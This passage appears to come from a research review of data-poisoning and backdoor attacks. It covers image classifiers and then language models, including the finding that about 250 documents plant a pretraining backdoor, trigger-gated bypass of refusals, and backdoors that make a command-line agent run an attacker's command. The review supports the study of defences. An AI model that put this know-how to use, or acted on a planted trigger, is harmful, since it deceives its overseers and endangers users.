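| GTSRB | Blended | 36.35% | 39.36% | 46.96% |
| GTSRB | SIG | 47.63% | 54.85% | 49.07% |

The pretrained model in the table learned from ImageNet photos without their labels. Both methods helped much more on CIFAR-10, whose images resemble ImageNet's, than on traffic signs. A surrogate trained on outside images could make the attack worse. With a different victim architecture and the outside images kept in separate classes, the Blended attack succeeded 16.58% of the time on traffic signs, compared with 24.89% for a random choice.

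On CIFAR-10, the attacker seems to lose little by not having the other classes. Nguyen and colleagues compared their method, which selects images using a pretrained model, with an earlier one that uses a model trained on the entire dataset. With 10% of the target class poisoned, the earlier method had attack success rates of 87.62% for BadNets, 58.20% for Blended and 80.76% for SIG, compared with 91.68%, 52.90% and 80.59% for the pretrained model. They concluded that the earlier method is no better, but their comparison lists 66.45% for the pretrained model on Blended, which in their main results is the figure for twice as much poison.

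The attacker benefits from having more images of the target class to choose from. With SIG and a 5% poisoning rate within the class, the success rate was 76.35% when the attacker could choose from all the target-class images, 70.65% with half of them and 68.92% with a fifth. Choosing images at random gave between 43% and 50%.

Faces were harder to attack. On a version of PubFig with 50 people, SIG succeeded 24.92% of the time when the attacker selected a fifth of one person's photos to poison, and 62.09% with half of them. With randomly chosen photos, the rates were 13.20% and 29.31%. Zeng and colleagues needed only three poisoned photos on a larger version of the same dataset, so choosing photos well helps the face contributor but does not replace a good trigger.

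Nguyen and colleagues also combined their method with Narcissus, again using 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images:

| Images that received the Narcissus trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Easiest to learn | 13.06% |
| Random | 56.16% |
| Hardest to learn | 89.65% |

The middle row is the original attack, which succeeded 97.36% of the time in Zeng and colleagues' test. The choice of target class may partly explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues generally attacked CIFAR-10's airplane class rather than its bird class, and airplane was also an unusually difficult label to induce in the *Bullseye Polytope* experiments. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, they measured 90.40% with randomly chosen images, slightly more than the original figure for that dataset. The results confirm that Narcissus works for other researchers, but with so few poisoned images, its success rate depends heavily on which images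 and which class the attacker has.

### Eminence: a trigger that moves every image to the same place

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, first released in December 2025, took a different approach to the trigger. Instead of strengthening one class, their attacker looks for a pattern that gives images of every class nearly the same feature vector. The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i\ne x_j}\left[\,\lVert F(t(x_i))-F(t(x_j))\rVert_2\,\right],\qquad t(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\varphi$$

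where $F$ is the feature extractor of a public surrogate, $\varphi$ is the trigger, and $\alpha$ is the strength at which the attacker mixes it into an image. Li and colleagues' second CLIP trigger had a similar aim.

Because the images come from many classes, the researchers expect the shared vector to fall in a gap between classes, where clean examples are scarce. A few poisoned images can then determine the label the victim's model gives that region. The same effect may have helped BlackCard, which used a plain black card.

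A supporting proof shows that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poisoned images. It assumes that each poisoned image changes the model independently of the others and that the training loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Deep networks generally don't meet these conditions, so the evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, or five images on CIFAR-10, the clean-label version succeeded at least 99% of the time against three convolutional networks in the black-box setting. It succeeded 88% to 90% of the time against three transformers. In a comparison at the same poisoning rate, the strongest competing attack, Narcissus, succeeded 39.1% of the time.

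It is unclear how much of the victim's data this attacker lacked. Feng and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the victim's task, model or data and relies on public surrogates and synthetic data. But when they describe the experiments, they say only that the attacker's and victim's architectures differed. In the white-box and gray-box settings, the attacker has a small sample from the victim's distribution. Unlike Narcissus, the attack also needs images from several classes to find its trigger, so someone with only their own photos would have to get the rest elsewhere.

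The attack's success rate was about 90% to 92.5% when the attacker's sample was 5% as large as the victim's training set, and at least 99.5% when it was 15% to 20% as large. The sample percentages compare the sizes of the two sets and don't measure how many images they shared.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the poisoned convolutional networks were 2.2 to 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the unpoisoned ones, although the paper's summary gives a loss below 0.5%. Ten poisoned images among 100,000 are unlikely to cause so large a drop, so the clean and poisoned models may have differed in some other way. It would be useful to replicate the experiment before concluding that five images are enough in general.

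### Attacks that still assume the full dataset

The attacker in *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still holds the entire clean training set, though the paper calls it black-box because it knows nothing about the victim's model. The attacker uses a public feature extractor to divide the images outside the target class into clusters, one for each image it will poison. It then adds the trigger to the most central image of each cluster and changes the label. The success rate averaged 96.30% over six combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack used only 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Access to the full training set is a reasonable assumption if the attacker republishes an altered copy of a public dataset and the victim downloads it. A contributor who supplies only the target class can't use this method, because it poisons images from the other classes.

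## 2022 to 2026: poisons designed without the victim's data

Most of the attackers who held only one class still trained a surrogate or used a public model to design or place their trigger. Some attacks need neither, because a formula or a random number generator produces the pattern. They can still depend on the victim's data in other ways, and the label "data-free" tends to merge three separate needs:

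- Design: data from which to work out the pattern.
- Carriers: training examples to put the pattern on.
- Dilution: an idea of how much clean data the victim will add, because this may determine how many carriers are enough.

### Noise computed from neighbouring pixels

In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) wanted to make images useless for training. The poisoner hosts the images and wants to stop others from scraping them to train models such as face recognition systems. The poisoner adds faint noise to every image but keeps the labels correct, and a network trained on these images should then do badly on clean ones.

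Earlier methods optimised the noise on a surrogate trained on the whole dataset. Autoregressive noise instead follows a fixed rule that computes each value from earlier ones:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_px_{t-p}$$

Here $x_t$ is the noise at one pixel, and the coefficients $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_p$ add up to 1. In an image, the rule uses eight values in a window of 3 by 3 pixels to determine the ninth. The poisoner starts from random numbers, so every image gets different noise, but the noise in all images of a class follows the same rule.

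A single row with two coefficients shows why a network can learn this easily. Suppose the rule for cats makes each value the average of the two before it. The rule for dogs takes 1.5 times the previous value and subtracts half of the one before that. A simple check for the cat rule is to average two neighbouring values and subtract the next one:

| Rule | Noise along the row | Result of the cat check |
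|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8, 0, 4, 2, 3, 2.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cat, different start | 2, 6, 4, 5, 4.5, 4.75 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Dog | 8, 0, −4, −6, −7, −7.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |

The coefficients add up to 1, so adding the noise to a photo with a uniform brightness of 100 raises every value by 100 without changing the results of the check. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and one such filter can perform this check. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, and it identified the rule behind every noise pattern without any training. A network that trains on the poisoned photos can therefore rely on the noise, which clean photos do not contain, instead of learning what cats look like.

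The table shows a network's accuracy on clean test images:

| Dataset | After training on clean images | After training on poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.40% | 6.77% |
| STL-10 (larger photos in ten classes) | 83.65% | 11.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.62% | 11.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.30% | 4.24% |

The first three datasets have ten classes each, and the researchers used the same ten sets of rules for all of them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed below 20% with seven different victim architectures. Two methods that optimise noise on a surrogate left the network in the table with 17% and 27% accuracy, so designing the noise without the data did not make it less effective.

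### A little clean data undoes most of the damage

The results above assume that the poisoner changes every training image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also left a random part of CIFAR-10 clean:

| Clean share of the training set | Accuracy using only the clean part | Accuracy using everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74.97% | 62.69% |
| 10% | 81.01% | 76.13% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 83.28% |
| 40% | 90.84% | 87.63% |

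When 2,500 of the 50,000 images were clean, accuracy rose from 11.75% to 62.69%. This is probably because the noise cannot help the network classify the clean images, so the network has to learn what they show. The poisoned images still lowered accuracy, since a victim who discarded them would have reached 74.97%. But with 60% of the set poisoned, the network was only six points less accurate than one trained on clean data.

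The noise can thus be designed without any data, but it must be added to almost the whole dataset. The method suits a website owner who wants to protect a collection, provided the scraper has few other sources. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues consider it very unlikely that an attacker could alter an entire dataset. A contributor with 1% of the images would achieve very little.

### A trigger derived on paper

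A backdoor needs far fewer carriers. The trigger in *Checkerboard* comes from a short calculation that uses no images. To help the trigger compete with the natural features of correctly labelled images, the researchers looked for a pattern that stands out as much as possible from the variation in natural images:

1. Add the same pattern $\delta$ to every image at strength $\alpha$. The average image shifts by $\alpha\delta$, and the spread of the images around the average stays the same.
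2. Measure how clearly the shift separates the altered images from the originals. The researchers used the Fisher ratio, the squared distance between two averages divided by the sum of the variances. For the most revealing weighted sum of pixels, it equals
$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$
where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how pixel values vary together in natural images. The ratio is large if the pattern changes images in a way that they rarely vary by themselves.
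3. An attacker without images does not know $\Sigma$. The researchers assumed that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and they used one pattern $g$ for all three colour channels. The quantity to maximise then becomes
$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,\qquad -1\le g_i\le 1,$$
where the first sum covers all pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants.
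4. The first sum is largest if all neighbours differ by 2, and the second if every value is 1 or −1. A checkerboard of alternating 1s and −1s achieves both, whatever the constants are. The only other solution is the same board with the signs swapped.

A block of 2 by 2 pixels, for example, has four pairs of neighbours. The first sum is 16 for a checkerboard, 8 for stripes and 0 for a flat colour.

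The calculation proves that the checkerboard is best by this measure, but not that a network will learn it most easily. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images. The checkerboard succeeded 95.72% of the time and a pattern calculated from the actual covariance of the training images succeeded 93.48% of the time, so access to the data did not improve the design.

However, the success rate depended heavily on the assumptions. It was only 10.23% with the real covariance and a different pattern allowed in each colour channel. Stripes can be the better solution if diagonal pixels also count as neighbours, and they succeeded 58.44% or 84.01% of the time, depending on their direction. An attacker who has no data and trains no model can't tell which assumptions are right.

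### Images to carry the trigger

The attacker in *Checkerboard* still needs images of the target class. The table gives results for one type of victim network, with the trigger at the same strength in training and testing:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Share of the target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% |
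| CelebA-8 (celebrity faces in eight classes) | 20 | 0.012% | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 (100 classes of ImageNet photos) | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% |

The attacker changed pixel values by at most 10 out of 255, or 16 on IN-100. The same trigger fooled clean models at most 5.20% of the time. Narcissus, whose optimised trigger needs a surrogate, succeeded 0.53% of the time in the same CIFAR-10 test, although its original tests used a stronger trigger and slightly more images.

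The paper assumes the attacker has access to the whole target class, but the attack picks its images at random and doesn't use the rest. A contributor who had only the selected images could presumably do as well. On CelebA-8, 20 of 46,088 images were enough, but on IN-100 the contributor would have to supply 520 images, two-fifths of a class.

The attacker also has to choose the right number of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image produced a success rate of 74.41%. On IN-100, the rate was 59.23% with 460 images and 83.76% with 520. An attacker who trains no surrogate avoids a lot of work but has no way to estimate how many images a new dataset requires. Success also depends on the victim's architecture. ViT-Small, a transformer, gave the attacker's label only 35.77% of the time with 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 53.58% with 100.

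Blurring is a partial defence. Strong blur reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero on CIFAR-10, but using a coarser checkerboard, with 2-by-2-pixel squares, and poisoning 100 images instead of 20 raised it back to between 51% and 71%.

### Language models and the number of documents

People who try to poison a language model rarely know what its training corpus contains. But they don't need anyone else's examples to carry the poison, because they can write their own documents and put them online. The main thing they don't know is how much other text the developer will use.

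To test how much this matters, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

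The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The poisoned documents combined the beginning of an ordinary text with the trigger and random tokens, so designing them required nothing from the victim's corpus. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and considered a rise of 50 a noticeable deterioration. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents.

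Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, 0.1% is about 7,000 documents in a corpus of 12 billion tokens and 155,000 in one of 260 billion, so an attacker who didn't know the size of the corpus could misjudge the number of documents needed by a factor of more than 20. If the required number is constant, 250 documents are enough in both cases and the attacker doesn't need to know the size.

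A plausible reason is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so more clean text adds little that contradicts its association with the gibberish. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may have offset some of the dilution in the main experiment, where model size and corpus size grew together. For a model of fixed size, the corpus varied only fourfold.

The fine-tuning experiments are better evidence on this point. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The size of the training set varied a hundredfold while the model stayed the same. The success rate $S$ roughly followed

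$$S=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the training set and $b$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 requires only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The researchers caution that many formulas fit the data about equally well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the amount of data changes, but it varies with training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the attacker needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at one-sixteenth of that rate. The order of the data also matters. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on 100,000 clean examples removed nearly all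 of the backdoor. An outsider usually can't control the training settings or the order of the data.

### When the aim is harder

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour, such as stealing data, in a frontier model. The largest model in their experiments was also much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours require more data.

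They also measured the gibberish backdoor right after pretraining, before the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Fine-tuning it to answer German questions in English then reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. That fine-tuning targeted the planted behaviour directly, which a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't do.

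Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder aim. They wanted an AI agent that works in a computer's command line to run a command of the attacker's choice. Their attacker knows nothing about the clean data, the model's architecture or the later training. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, and then trained them as agents on clean data. The table shows results for the largest model after all this training:

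| Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A type of file path that occurs naturally in the user's request | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| A rare string that the attacker has to insert | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poison never produced the command. In this experiment, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues also tested lower rates with the rare string, using one training run per rate. With 2,500 poisoned documents, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 1.4% of test prompts, compared with 20.0% for 500,000 in a comparable run.

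For this aim, ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment had only a slight effect. It is unclear how much of this is due to the harder behaviour and how much to the clean training that followed. The experiments also don't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows, because every corpus was the same size. They do suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the 32-attempt success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

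### Aims for which the share matters

An attacker may want to change a model's behaviour without using a trigger, in which case clean text directly counteracts the poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poison in public discussions could make models prefer one of two entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 55.3% of the time. Poison raised this rate by 3.0 percentage points at 0.001% of tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01% and 18.6 points at 0.1%.

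The effect grew gradually, with no clear threshold. In a corpus of fixed size, the number and share of poisoned documents rise together, so their effects can't be separated using these figures. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the planted behaviour was strongest in the largest model.

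When the aim is to make a model worse in general, researchers describe the damage in terms of the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $C$ and $a$ are parameters fitted to the results. Both changed during training and with the size of the model. If they are held fixed and an attacker submits the same number of documents to a corpus 20 times as large, the rate falls to a twentieth and the damage falls by a factor of $20^a$. An attacker with this aim therefore needs at least a rough idea of the size of the corpus, as the poisoner with autoregressive noise does.

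The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, which surprised the researchers. They proved that if the training loss depends smoothly on the poisoning rate, the damage from a small rate should normally grow with its square, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. To explain the difference, they propose that some of what a model learns comes from rare, extreme examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces exposure to the poison but also loses some of this information. In a simplified model, balancing these two effects produces exponents that are not whole numbers. That this also happens in real language models is still a hypothesis.

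### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where diluting the poisoned data helps the attacker, although dilution is usually assumed to help the victim or make no difference. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German, and a copy of the original model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72.0% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

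The poisoned lists always combine two features, the number task and the name, and either could explain the German. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which is the larger feature, so nothing happens in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the German and leave the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the behaviour that appears in conversation is

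$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated ($q=0$), $L$ stays at 0.03.

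The experimental results match the model on this point. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the copy never answered in German. Clean data also strengthened the poison in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Its training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled as 7. The classifier labelled 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

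An attacker who tests poison on a surrogate with too little matching data could therefore wrongly conclude that it doesn't work. A victim who inspects a contributor's files separately could make the same mistake. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets always contained equal numbers of poisoned harmful requests with the trigger and refused harmful requests without it. The refusals provide the same kind of contrast, so the study's results may not apply to a victim whose data lacks it.

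The attack still needed a minimum amount of poison. With 100,000 clean lists, the German backdoor appeared only when there were about 500 or more poisoned ones. Extra clean data also began to weaken the backdoor once a batch, the examples used in one training step, contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Pretraining poison is usually much sparser than that. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their language models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters.
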